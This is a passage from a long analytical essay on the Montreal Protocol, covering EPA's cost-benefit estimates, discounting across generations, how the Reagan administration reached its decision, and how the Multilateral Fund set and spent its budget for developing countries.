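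### The discount rate and people not yet born

The discount rate matters more than any other assumption. Raising it from 0% to 6% cuts the benefit by a factor of 800 but the cost by only a factor of 12, because the costs begin immediately and most of the deaths come generations later.

EPA's main discount rate of 2% reduced the weight given to future deaths even less than it seems to, because the agency also assumed that the value of a statistical life would grow with income, by about 1.5% a year until 2075, since richer people will pay more to reduce a risk. This growth offset most of the discounting. A death in 2075 is valued at about $11.5 million in that year, which discounting at 2% reduces to $1.9 million. If the value had stayed at $3 million, the present value would be only $0.5 million. At a 6% discount rate, the same death counts for about $60,000, even with the growing value.

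EPA estimated that the Protocol would prevent 3.65 million deaths. About 49,000 of these, or 1.3%, would be among people already alive when it made the estimate, 22% among people born from 1986 to 2029, and 76% among people born from 2030 to 2075. The choice of discount rate matters so much here because it is mainly a decision about how much one generation should spend to protect others.

Stephen DeCanio, who worked on the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers at the time, reports in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that officials recognised the valuation of risk and fairness between generations as ethical questions that the economic analysis could not avoid. They adopted a principle of intergenerational neutrality, under which a person's welfare counts equally no matter when that person is born. DeCanio argues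 that, given this principle, any reasonable comparison of benefits and costs overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow notes that scholars going back to the economist Frank Ramsey have opposed any discounting of future welfare, most often because it violates equal treatment between generations. Some of them would still limit the sacrifice that early generations have to make. Treating generations equally is compatible with discounting future sums of money, because a dollar invested today will be worth more in 50 years, and people who are richer by then will get less out of an extra dollar.

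Those reasons also support the main argument for a higher discount rate. Sunstein points out that future generations will probably be much richer, and that spending which reduces national wealth today leaves them with less. If the money for CFC controls were instead invested at 6% a year for a century, it would grow more than 300-fold and could pay for a great deal of cancer treatment. But no one proposed to set up such a fund, and without one, the people who kept the money would mostly not be the people who got the cancers. *Environmental Risks and Future Generations* (Howarth 1992) lists ozone depletion among the long-term problems for which cost-benefit analysis has limited ability to address fairness between generations.

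The 2% discount rate was also far below the 10% that the White House budget office then prescribed for most federal analyses. EPA did not publish a test at 10%. Between 2% and 6%, the benefit-cost ratio for avoided deaths falls by roughly half with each percentage point. If it kept falling at that pace, it would reach 1 to 1 near 10%, so at the government's usual rate the treaty might have barely broken even on avoided deaths alone. This extrapolation is rough, but it supports DeCanio's view that the case for the treaty depended heavily on an ethical judgment.

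A calculation limited to people already alive avoids most of this dispute. If the 49,000 deaths among them came on average 50 years later, EPA's main assumptions would value preventing them at about $115 billion, more than five times the cost of the Protocol under fast adoption. At a 6% discount rate, the benefit would be about $17 billion and the cost $5 billion. Americans who cared only about their own generation would therefore still have had a reason to support the treaty, though the ratio of benefits to costs would have been far below 170 to 1.

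In its guidelines for economic analyses, EPA (2024) has since asked its analysts to show the effect of discounting by presenting the full stream of benefits and costs both with and without it.

### A forecast of losing half the ozone layer

The benefits are so large because EPA measured them against a baseline in which CFC use, without controls, would grow by about 4% a year until 2000 and 2.5% a year until 2050, when it would be about six times the 1986 level. The table shows the ozone loss that its model projected.

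| Year | No controls | CFC freeze | The Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 4.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 2050 | 15.7% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 2075 | 50% | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 7.6% | 1.2% |

The two values of 50% are a maximum that EPA imposed because the data behind the model did not support the larger losses it produced. The agency said this maximum understated the long-term damage. A critic could reply that a model already at the edge of its data should not be trusted at 50% either. When EPA tested a maximum of 30%, the benefit fell by nearly half.

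The projected number of cancers depends heavily on these extreme losses, because the formula for the most common fatal type rises steeply. EPA calculated the change in cases as follows, where *b* is a number estimated from studies of skin cancer in the population:

fractional change in cases = (1 + fractional change in ultraviolet exposure)^*b* − 1

For squamous cell carcinoma in white men, *b* was about 2, so a 10% increase in exposure would raise the number of cases by 21%, and doubling exposure would roughly quadruple it. EPA assumed that 3.75% of these cases would be fatal and that people who were not white would be unaffected. Squamous cell carcinoma accounts for 87% of the additional deaths in the no-controls baseline. Melanoma, whose link to sunlight was more controversial in 1987, accounts for only 6%, so the controversy had little effect on the total.

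Later modelling broadly supports the forecast. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. EPA's model underestimated depletion in the early years because it left out the reactions on cloud particles that cause the ozone hole. The agency acknowledged that it had not yet taken account of recent evidence that depletion was worse than expected.

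The baseline assumes that governments and consumers would have kept increasing their use of CFCs for decades while skin cancer rates multiplied. They would probably have acted at some point, in which case the benefit of the 1987 treaty would be the benefit of acting earlier. EPA did not estimate that benefit, which would be smaller than $3,575 billion, though CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that even a ten-year delay would have done lasting damage.

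### Why the death count more than tripled

EPA's estimates of deaths changed a great deal between the memo and the final analysis. Moore's figure for a freeze plus a 20% cut was 992,900 deaths avoided. In 1988, EPA's figure for the same policy and the same generations was about 3.49 million. (Some writers cite more than five million skin cancer deaths without controls. That number includes people born between 2075 and 2165.)

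The increase comes almost entirely from the no-controls baseline, so it gives little reason to distrust the whole analysis. The estimate of additional deaths avoided by going from a 20% cut to a 50% cut hardly changed, from 78,700 in 1987 to 75,900 in 1988. The value placed on avoiding those deaths also changed little, from $106 billion in 1987 dollars to $86 billion in 1985 dollars.

EPA did not explain the difference from the 1987 count. Part of it probably came from EPA's growth assumptions, which it had raised since the previous draft because CFC production in 1986 and 1987 was higher than expected. Small changes in growth add up over decades, and the formula for cancer cases magnifies them. The numbers negotiators needed to choose between a modest cut and a deeper one were therefore much more stable than the headline total.

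### Sunscreen, hats and better medicine

Both sets of figures also assume that people would go on behaving as they did in the 1980s. The talking points in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder acknowledge this assumption but defend it on the grounds that people value going outside without extensive protection from the sun, so giving that up would itself be a loss. They add that a breakthrough in cancer treatment might be very expensive.

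The defence is correct but does not remove the bias. People would cover up or stay indoors only if they found that less unpleasant than the extra risk. The harm from ozone loss, including the nuisance of avoiding the sun, would therefore be smaller than if no one reacted, though how much smaller is unclear. The background paper for the May meeting noted that changes in behaviour had so far tended to increase skin cancer, and that other changes could reduce it.

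EPA tried to allow for some of this in 1988. It estimated that the net benefit would drop from $3,419 billion to $2,612 billion if skin cancer death rates fell gradually to 25% below their 1985 level by 2100 because people spent less time in the sun. The agency did not subtract the value of the outdoor activities people would give up, which it expected to be substantial. If death rates from all causes fell by 75% among people over 35, the net benefit would be $1,089 billion.

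### The attack on the later estimate

EPA's estimates grew again when the parties moved from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. In the early 1990s the agency estimated the benefits of its ozone rules at $8 trillion to $32 trillion. This fourfold range may come largely from the choice of value for a statistical life, since the two values in the 1988 analysis, $3 million and $12 million, also differ by a factor of four.

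The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, attacked this estimate in the early 2000s. CEI's *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* accuses the agency of grossly overstating the danger. According to CEI, many studies had conceded that no one had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet radiation, and no clear evidence linked ozone loss to rising rates of skin cancer.

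CEI also accused EPA of inconsistency. Ground-level ozone harms the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet radiation. When EPA tightened its limit on this ozone, it declined to count the additional skin cancers that might result. A federal court ruled in 1999 that the agency had to consider them. EPA responded in 2001 that the effects were "too uncertain" and probably very small, and left the limit unchanged.

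The absence of a rise in radiation is weak evidence against the estimate, because EPA predicted a large increase for a world without controls, and the controls had been in force for more than a decade when CEI wrote. Richard McKenzie and colleagues tested this in 2019 with long-term measurements from sites with clean air. Peak ultraviolet levels had stayed almost constant for about 20 years, while their models showed an increase of about 20% at middle latitudes without the Protocol. The lack of a clear trend in skin cancer is also expected, since the disease takes decades to develop and depends heavily on how much time people spend in the sun.

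The charge of inconsistency has more force, because EPA called the effect of reduced smog on skin cancer too uncertain to count in one rule after using the same relationship between ozone and skin cancer to calculate trillions of dollars of benefits in another. EPA could reasonably say that reducing smog changes the total amount of ozone overhead very little, so it would cause few extra cancers. CEI, using figures from EPA and the Department of Energy, estimated that the smog rule would cause thousands.

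A more recent study estimates that the Protocol will prevent more skin cancers than EPA projected in 1988, but fewer deaths. In 2021 Sasha Madronich and colleagues estimated that the treaty, with all its later amendments, will prevent 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. EPA had estimated that the original treaty would prevent about 174 million cases and 3.65 million deaths among people born before 2075. If EPA had used 2.3 million deaths and changed nothing else, its benefit-cost ratio would have been a little over 100 to 1.

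## Did cost-benefit analysis decide the matter?

Scholars and former officials disagree about how much the study by the Council of Economic Advisers mattered in 1987. A benefit-cost ratio of 100 to 1 is a good reason to sign a treaty, but it may not have been why the United States signed. If the study settled American policy, the ozone case is an example of rough cost estimates being good enough to guide a decision. If the United States acted mainly for other reasons, the case is weaker evidence of how good cost estimates need to be.

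### Sunstein, Benedick and Grundmann

Sunstein argues that "a form of purely domestic cost-benefit analysis" drove the American decision. He relies mainly on Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the US delegation and later wrote a history of the talks. There, Benedick called the Council's study a "major break" in the administration's internal debate.

In 2012 Sunstein repeated the claim in the New York Times and presented President Reagan as a model for climate policy. Within days Reiner Grundmann, who studies science and technology policy, replied in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann 2012), denying that the analysis was decisive. In his account, a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials at EPA, NASA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme pushed the treaty through despite long resistance from Reagan's White House.

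Grundmann also relies on Benedick's book, which partly supports each side. Benedick wrote that the study helped to sway officials who had stayed out of the debate. But according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he called only the interventions of George Shultz, the secretary of state, "decisive". Sunstein's other evidence is EPA's 1988 comparison of costs and benefits, which appeared too late to influence a decision made in June 1987.

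The dispute runs together three claims: that officials did a cost-benefit analysis, that the analysis supported the cuts, and that it caused the decision.

### The analysis and the cuts it supported

The first claim is certain. Moore's memo survives, and Sprinkel, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, was due to present a cost-benefit analysis to the Domestic Policy Council on 11 June. The administration had made an earlier comparison in Eileen Claussen's draft testimony of 8 May, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (1987) folder, which set EPA's estimates of costs beside its estimates of benefits. EPA projected 2 million additional early deaths from skin cancer without controls, and expected a global freeze to prevent 1.8 million of them and a 50% cut 1.9 million. The Council of Economic Advisers put a dollar value on those deaths, and its analysis carried added authority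 because its economists usually opposed regulation.

The second claim is well supported for the freeze and the first 20% cut, but less well supported for the further 30%. A summary prepared for Reagan in June described further reductions as justified "in a majority of cases", depending on what officials learned before making them.

By then officials were also arguing over whether the second cut should take effect automatically, unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it, or only if a majority voted for it. The study had little bearing on that choice, because a cut worth $106 billion would be worth that under either rule. To choose, officials needed to judge how the parties would vote and how chemical companies would respond to a firm date, and Moore estimated neither. Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, argued that only a firm schedule would give companies enough reason to develop safer substitutes.

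### A position older than the study

On 28 November 1986, almost six months before Moore wrote his memo, the US State Department approved a negotiating mandate known as Circular 175. It called for a near-term freeze, then cuts of up to 95%, with regular scientific reviews. Militello (2019) notes in *The Battle of Montreal* that an accompanying draft illustrated the cuts in stages of 20%, 50% and 90%. The mandate was stronger than the treaty that followed. The stated reasons for the cuts were to provide a margin of safety while research continued, to encourage substitutes and to let industry plan.

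The mandate also gave a legal reason for seeking a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued EPA, and the court order approving their settlement required the agency to propose a decision on further CFC rules by 1 May 1987, a deadline later moved to 1 December. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA had to propose controls on any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. This duty applied even if EPA had not shown that the benefits of controls exceeded their costs. Members of Congress had also introduced bills to cut American CFC use by up to 95%, whatever other countries did.

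Officials who expected the courts or Congress to act compared the treaty with controls on American companies alone, rather than with no controls. This made the treaty much easier to justify. EPA estimated in 1988 that it would cost the United States no more than acting alone and bring $2,202 billion more in benefits. Even without putting a value on human life, officials could see the advantage of having foreign competitors face the same restrictions.

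Industry could see it too. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which had opposed all controls, endorsed a "reasonable global limit" on the growth of production capacity. Its members also had commercial motives, but they changed position eight months before the Council's study.

Officials' fear of US-only rules is also hard to reconcile with Sunstein's point that the country would have gained even by acting alone. He says officials' perceptions of the costs and benefits are what matter, and Shultz perceived unilateral controls as "the worst possible outcome" for American industry and consumers.

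### The fight in the cabinet

The mandate came under attack early in 1987. In February Paul Gigot, a White House fellow, questioned whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the opposition. Hodel reportedly told a meeting that Americans could protect themselves with hats and sunscreen, and the press ridiculed him for it, according to Time. David Doniger, then a lawyer at NRDC, said in BackStory's *Saving the Ozone Layer* that he learned of the remark from someone who had just left the meeting.

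The Domestic Policy Council met on 20 May, five days after Moore's memo, but did not settle the matter. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), a briefing written on 9 June, described the agencies as still deeply divided. If the study was a major break, its effect was not immediate.

On 1 June Shultz wrote to Edwin Meese, the attorney general, who chaired the Domestic Policy Council. Shultz's staff had warned him, in a memo published by the National Security Archive, that Interior and the science office were reopening an agreed position. Shultz argued that a retreat would embarrass the United States abroad, cause a backlash at home and invite US-only controls. He discussed costs but did not mention the ratio of benefits to costs. He believed that industry could absorb the 20% cut with existing products and processes, and that 8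 to 12 years was long enough for the market to produce substitutes for the next 30%.

In his reply the next day, Meese (1987) told Shultz that several members of the Council had asked about the science, the effects on health, and "a study of predicted costs and benefits". Shultz saw this review as a source of delay. The study's result mattered even if it did not create the American position, because an unfavourable result could have given the treaty's opponents the economic argument they lacked.

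On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to seek a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50% and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. In a briefing four days later, Benedick advised the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead, to stress the same political risks that Shultz had. He mentioned Sprinkel's analysis only as an agenda item. He was not even sure of the economists' support, and listed their council as "possibly" among the agencies whose staff questioned an automatic 30% cut.

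The best evidence for Sunstein comes from the Council of Economic Advisers. In the talking points in *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), prepared for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June, the Council acknowledged that it was "initially skeptical" and changed its view after examining the data, so the cost-benefit analysis appears to have persuaded the economists who did it. Even so, in the same two pages they warned that Congress or the courts might force controls on American companies while foreign producers got "a free ride".

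### What Reagan approved

After the meeting on 18 June, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." On 24 June he initialed his choices on a ten-issue options paper from the Domestic Policy Council. The table shows the three issues that concerned the depth of the cuts.

| Option Reagan approved | Supporters | Agencies that preferred something weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1986 levels | All | None |
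| 20% cut, automatic unless two-thirds of parties vote against it | EPA, State, Justice, Health, Energy, the trade representative and the Council on Environmental Quality; Commerce and Defense, except for CFC-113 | Interior, the science office |
| Further 30% cut, automatic unless two-thirds of parties vote against it | EPA, State | Justice, Health, Energy, Defense, the trade representative, the Council on Environmental Quality, Commerce, Interior, the science office |

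On the last issue, Reagan sided with two agencies against nine. The Council of Economic Advisers appears on neither side. The options paper has only one paragraph on cost-benefit analysis, three sentences long, with no dollar figures or ratio. That paragraph supports the freeze and the 20% cut but makes the case for going further depend on later information, a position close to that of the agencies Reagan overruled. Another paragraph contains a warning to Reagan that Congress and the courts might impose US-only reductions if the talks failed.

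The National Security Archive calls what changed between 18 and 24 June "something of a mystery" and suggests several explanations. On the evening of the meeting, Whitehead sent Howard Baker, the White House chief of staff, a letter setting out the State Department's view on every option. Shultz had also urged Reagan to see the treaty as an "insurance policy", according to Roll Call's *On environment, Shultz diverged from current GOP* (2021). Hearings on the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives. The Archive adds that the cost-benefit analysis "must have also played a major role", but it infers this and cites no document in which Reagan explained his choice.

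The third claim, that the analysis caused the decision, is therefore poorly supported. The American position predated the analysis, the legal threat gave officials a separate reason to want a treaty, and the study could not settle the most disputed issue. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the study made it hard to attack the freeze and the first cut on economic grounds when opponents were looking for reasons to retreat. DeCanio, who was on the Council's staff, makes a claim about as strong in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, crediting economic arguments with "a significant role".

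Grundmann is right that the analysis was not decisive, but "despite White House resistance" is too simple. The Council of Economic Advisers was itself part of the president's office. The resistance came from several departments and part of the White House staff, and Reagan eventually overruled them, choosing the strongest option presented to him. The State Department's *Preface* to its published documents on the period describes the administration's response to the ozone treaties as "generally positive".

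Militello sees the fight as one between two kinds of nationalism. One side wanted to extend existing American regulation to the rest of the world, and the other wanted to protect American business and sovereignty from regulation and treaties. This describes the two camps fairly well, and it helps explain how the treaty could appeal to some of the second camp, since its limits would bind foreign companies that had never faced an American-style aerosol ban.

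### Europe changed without a comparable study

Britain, France and Italy had led the opposition to international controls and shaped the position of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. They had more to lose than the United States because their companies exported CFCs and products containing them, and the Community had become the world's largest CFC producer after the American aerosol ban. Sunstein adds that the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest manufacturers, and that industry warned of losing tens of thousands of jobs. European officials considered the evidence speculative and accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". Some suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes.

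The Community began to change its position in spring 1987. In March its environment ministers agreed on a common approach to the talks, the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament (Hansard, 1987). By 1 June, according to Shultz, the Community had proposed a freeze and an automatic 20% cut and had agreed to consider a further 30%.

Accounts of this change give several causes, but a cost-benefit study is not among them. Grundmann points to the election of Green members to the West German parliament and to Britain's being outmanoeuvred within the Community. But the Greens first won seats in 1983, four years before the Community changed its position, so their election can explain only part of the change. Benedick reports that West German and Japanese officials told the Americans that high-level approaches from Washington had made them reconsider. He had a stake in the success of American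 diplomacy, but his account fits the timing better.

The effect of the ozone hole is harder to judge. In the Los Angeles Times article *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, the chemist F. Sherwood Rowland said the hole "changed everything" and got governments to believe there was a problem. Militello thinks it had a negligible effect on the negotiations. Both could be right if the hole alarmed ministers and voters, but negotiators kept it out of their formal arguments because they had no agreed explanation for it.

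Sunstein concedes that the Europeans may not have understood their own costs and benefits. Many Europeans have fair skin and faced much the same cancer risk as Americans, so a calculation like Moore's would probably have favoured controls in Europe too, well before 1987. European governments first resisted a treaty that was probably in their interest and then accepted it, and no formal analysis prompted either choice.

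Sunstein can answer that governments also weigh costs and benefits informally. He writes of an "informal echo" of the analysis among citizens and officials, who sensed that the risk was serious and the cost low. This is plausible, but it is a different and weaker thesis, because almost any decision can be described afterwards as one whose perceived benefits exceeded its costs, especially if the benefits include a good reputation abroad or less criticism from the Senate.

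Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who served in the US government from 1992 to 2001, makes a related criticism in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008). He argues that American positions emerge from bargaining among agencies that have different mandates, values and legal duties, and that treat cost-benefit analysis differently. He also objects that such analysis leaves out ethical considerations, and that countries seek more than economic gain. Magraw was writing mainly about the Kyoto Protocol, and he joined the government too late to witness the ozone decision. Still, his description matches the options paper of June 1987, where the agencies had the same analysis but reached three different conclusions about the second cut.

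### The treaty as a precaution

Governments may instead have acted out of precaution, limiting a plausible and lasting danger before anyone had proved it. The treaty's preamble commits the parties to "precautionary measures", though it also refers to technical and economic considerations. Shultz told Meese that scientific certainty was "probably unattainable" and called the American position a prudent way to manage risk. The options paper given to Reagan similarly recommended strong action because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long, though it acknowledged that controls should ideally rest on reliable evidence of harm.

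The science was still unsettled. According to the background paper for the May meeting, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, measured ozone above 35 kilometres exceeded the models' figures by as much as 30% to 50%. Interpretations of the global trend ranged from no obvious human effect to a decline two to three times as large as theory predicted. But Militello goes too far in describing a treaty made against "speculative dangers", because officials had a well-developed theory and a forecast, even though atmospheric measurements had not confirmed them. The background paper also reported that all the models predicted similar ozone losses for a given level of emissions.

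Precaution and cost-benefit analysis are also closer than the dispute makes them seem. Someone who buys insurance compares a premium with a possible loss, and Moore's figures allow the same comparison. Suppose an official gave EPA's forecast only a 10% chance of being right and assumed that CFCs would otherwise do no harm. The expected benefit of the freeze and first cut would fall from $1,328 billion to about $133 billion, still ten times Moore's cost ceiling of $13 billion. The policy would break even at a probability of about 1%. Hodel's allies could have strongly doubted the science and still had reason to support these first steps.

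The further 30% cut is a harder case. At a 10% probability, its expected benefit falls from $106 billion to about $11 billion, and Moore had no cost estimate to compare with it. But this calculation assumes that the models could only have overstated ozone loss. The loss over Antarctica was far larger than any of them had predicted, so an official who distrusted the forecast also had reason to fear that losses would exceed it.

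## Who paid for developing countries, and how was the sum set?

The studies that Reagan's officials argued over counted only American costs and benefits. Developing countries wanted to know who would pay to convert their factories. Governments settled this in London in June 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund, although nobody could tell them the total cost of conversion.

### Why a ten-year delay was not enough

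In 1987 the parties let Article 5 countries delay compliance by ten years and promised to help them obtain substitutes and to "facilitate" aid and credit, but the treaty did not specify an amount, a donor or an institution. India and China stayed out. Both used very little CFC per person, and richer countries had released most of the chlorine already in the stratosphere. The delay postponed the cost of switching without reducing it, and could even raise it, since a country that spent those ten years building CFC plants would then have to close them early.

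China and India's absence from the treaty mattered because of their size. They had about two billion people between them in 1990, and outside the treaty they had no limit on consumption. Even at 0.3 kilograms per person, the limit for Article 5 status, they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year. That is not far below the 740,000 tonnes that industrial countries consumed in 1990, according to *Technology and learning in a global MAC curve* (Grover, 2014).

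The parties began work on a funding system at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. India, China and Brazil attended the talks in Geneva in February 1990 as non-members. One delegation warned there that developing countries could not comply on time without an agreement on money, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Second Meeting* (1990).

### The cost studies of 1990

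The negotiators had several rough estimates. *The Costs to Developing Countries of Meeting the Terms* (Markandya, 1990) calculated that more expensive substitutes would cost developing countries $1.8 billion in present value up to 2008, and that closing CFC plants before they wore out would add at most $155 million. Markandya described these figures as orders of magnitude because he did not know how fast the price of substitutes would fall as production expanded.

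The estimated cost to India depended heavily on whether owners could keep refilling old refrigerators and air conditioners with CFCs. Consultants who presented a study of India in Geneva put the cost up to 2010 at $1.2 billion. If refilling could continue, the figure fell to $120 million, with a further $140 million a year after 2010. In a later review of the evidence, *The Costs to Developing Countries of Entering the Montreal Protocol*, Markandya (1990) thought the higher figure unrealistic. He argued that a market in recycled CFCs would develop if millions of people were about to lose working appliances for lack of refrigerant.

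Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told the Geneva meeting that there could "perhaps never be an exact estimation of total cost", but he did not think this should delay a fund. The delegates decided that it was too early to send governments a total, but that work on the funding should continue without one.

They turned instead to a smaller question, the cost of the first three years. At Tolba's request, EPA prepared an estimate, which Claussen (1990), in *Preliminary Analysis of Capital Costs for CFC Reductions for First Three Years*, sent to the negotiators in April. EPA invented a typical medium-sized developing country with 10 packaging-foam factories, 10 refrigerator makers, 40 aerosol plants, 500 workshops that serviced car air conditioners, and so on. Converting all of them would cost roughly $14 million. Six real countries, including Egypt, Mexico and Thailand,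 resembled this model, and EPA assumed that 18 smaller ones would each need about a fifth as much:

6 × $14 million + 18 × $3 million = $138 million

EPA expected countries to spend this over two to five years, including about $100 million in the first three. If India, China and other large countries joined, the three-year cost would rise by between $50 million and $100 million.

Markandya compared EPA's estimate with one by Metroeconomica, a British consulting company. The EPA column below assumes that the large countries join.

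| Cost in 1991–93 | Metroeconomica | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Converting factories and equipment | $200 million | $150–200 million |
| Technical assistance | $10 million | $9–12 million |
| Coordination and information | $10 million | $3 million |
| Total without operating costs | $220 million | $162–215 million |
| Operating costs | $98 million | not estimated |

The agreement between the two totals, which Markandya called "remarkably close", is weaker evidence than it looks. Metroeconomica's $200 million matches an initial allocation he had proposed in January, when he warned that any estimate would be extremely difficult without studies of individual countries. When he applied EPA's formula item by item, he got a range of $176 million to $344 million. In the first data from Egypt, the cost of converting the country's refrigerator makers was $2.3 million, more than ten times what EPA had assumed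 for a country of that kind.

He still recommended setting a budget. Operating costs could wait, he wrote, because the parties could compensate countries for them afterwards.

### The American objection

In May 1990 the US government announced that it opposed any new money for the fund, arguing that the World Bank could manage with what it already had. White House chief of staff John Sununu and the budget office were behind this position. They worried less about ozone than about climate change, where a similar promise to developing countries could cost far more.

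The ozone bill itself was small. The United States expected to pay a quarter of the fund, or between $28 million and $54 million over three years by EPA's own figures. The other industrial countries were ready to contribute. Members of Congress, American chemical companies and Margaret Thatcher, whose government was about to host the London meeting, all urged President George H. W. Bush to reconsider. In mid-June the White House reversed itself, on condition that the fund set no precedent.

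### What the parties agreed in London

By then negotiators had been working from two rival proposals. One came from the Group of 77 developing countries with China, Finland and the Netherlands, and the other from Britain. The table compares both with the final text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*.

| | Group of 77 and partners | Britain | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs covered | "all the incremental costs" | "agreed incremental costs" | "all agreed incremental costs" |
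| Who must pay | Industrial countries | All parties | Industrial countries |
| Shares based on | CFC and halon use in 1986 | UN scale | UN scale |
| Who runs it | A committee of the parties | The World Bank, under the parties' rules | A committee of the parties, with help from the World Bank and UN agencies |

The developing countries won on who would pay and who would be in charge, but Britain got its way on the donors' shares, which follow the scale used for the UN's budget and depend mainly on national income. The donors promised to meet only "agreed" incremental costs, so they owe nothing until the Fund's Executive Committee has accepted a cost. A promise to meet all incremental costs would have committed them to an unknown total. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) gives donors and recipients seven seats each on the committee. The parties decide on the Fund by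 consensus if they can. Otherwise they need a two-thirds majority that includes most of the countries on each side, so neither side can outvote the other.

The parties approved $160 million for 1991–93 and allowed for another $80 million if more countries joined, which in practice meant India and China. Both amounts were somewhat above the EPA's estimates. The full $240 million fell between Metroeconomica's totals with and without operating costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

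The last paragraph of Article 10 met the American condition by stating that the funding arrangement is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" for other environmental problems. UNEP's *Some Language for consideration by the Parties* (1990), a draft dated 19 June, does not contain this clause, so negotiators must have added it during the final ten days of talks.

People usually call this the no-precedent clause, but it only prevents anyone from treating the ozone agreement as a commitment to copy the Fund. Governments could still choose to copy it, and two years later they did so in part. In the climate convention of 1992, industrial countries committed to paying developing countries' "agreed full incremental costs" for certain measures. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* (1999) notes similar arrangements in the biodiversity treaty. However, climate negotiators never created anything as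 closely tied to binding schedules. The sums at stake are also much larger, and rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020.

The 19 June draft would also have made developing countries' obligations "subject to" financial help. The parties softened this in London. Article 5 countries remain bound by the schedule, but the treaty acknowledges that their ability to meet it will depend on that help, and a country that falls behind for lack of funds can ask the parties to take this into account.

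### How the Fund spends without a known total

The procedure begins with a list of the costs the Fund may cover. The Geneva draft of March 1990 included converting production lines, buying patents, retraining workers, scrapping CFC plants early and, for a limited period, paying for more expensive materials. To keep claims down, it required applicants to choose the most cost-effective option and subtract any savings. It also excluded factories built after substitutes became available; otherwise a company could have built a CFC factory in order to be paid for converting it. The Executive Committee later set that cut-off at 25 July 1995.

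Each government then prepares a country programme, which sets out how much of each chemical its industries use and how it plans to phase them out. Companies propose projects through their governments, usually with the help of the World Bank or a UN agency. The Fund's staff revise the proposals with the applicants in the weeks before each committee meeting. Grover, who interviewed two Fund officials, found that the committee therefore sees very few projects it cannot approve. The Fund keeps no record of projects that drop out beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the staff are.

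Approval also depends on the cost per kilogram, with kilograms weighted as they are in the treaty's limits. In 1995 the Executive Committee set a maximum for each industry, such as $4.40 a kilogram for aerosols and $13.76 for household refrigerators. A refrigerator maker that used 100 tonnes of CFC a year could therefore receive at most $1.376 million. If the conversion cost more, the company had to cover the rest itself.

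Every three years, a panel of technical experts makes a non-binding estimate of how much money developing countries will need to meet their next deadlines. According to the Multilateral Fund, the parties use this estimate to negotiate the Fund's next budget, called a replenishment.

The parties thus replaced one large unknown with many small estimates. No one in 1990 could say what it would cost to remove CFCs from India's economy by 2010, but an engineer could price new foam machines for one factory. If the early budgets were too low, the parties could correct them three years later. Mistakes would also have cost the donors little, since even the full $240 million came to $80 million a year for all of them together. A much larger fund could use the same procedure, but its donors would risk more by joining before they knew the total.

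### A refrigerator factory in Algeria

A refrigeration project that the Fund approved for Algeria in 1994 shows how the incremental-cost rule works. The factories switched from CFC-11 to cyclopentane for blowing the insulating foam in refrigerator walls, and from CFC-12 to HFC-134a as the refrigerant. Cyclopentane is flammable, so the change required storage tanks and safety equipment as well as new foam machines. The factories also needed leak detectors, new equipment to fill the refrigerators with refrigerant, and trials of redesigned models.

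The Fund paid $6.5 million to eliminate 425 tonnes of annual use, or about $15,300 a tonne. Grover does not break down the grant, so the amounts in this table are invented to show how the rule could produce that total.

| Item | Company's cost | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Foam machines, cyclopentane storage and safety equipment | $5.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Refrigerant equipment, leak detectors and trials | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
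| Larger factory building | $1.0 million | none |
| Extra machines to increase output | $1.5 million | none |
| Savings from cheaper operation | – | −$0.5 million |
| Total | $9.5 million | $6.5 million |

In this example, the company spends $9.5 million. The Fund deducts $2.5 million for expansion, which the company would have to pay for even without the treaty, and the $0.5 million that the new process saves. The remaining $6.5 million is the incremental cost.

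The Fund pays all the costs it accepts and nothing towards the others. It does not cover research and development or a new electricity supply, and it will not pay for better equipment than the conversion requires. One official told Grover that the standard was closer to a Skoda than a Mercedes. The Fund bases the amount on the expected cost at the time of approval and makes no allowance for later changes in technology. Inspectors then visit the factory to check that the company has destroyed the old machines, because otherwise it could sell them or go back to using CFCs.

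### Unit costs fell, then rose

Grover's working paper, written at the London School of Economics, covers projects in 145 countries. By the end of 2012, the Fund had approved 7,060 projects at a cost of $3.2 billion in 2012 prices. About four-fifths of the money went into physical conversions and most of the rest into technical assistance, training and planning. The projects eliminated about 276,600 tonnes of annual consumption, 86.5% of the total reduction in Article 5 countries since 1990.

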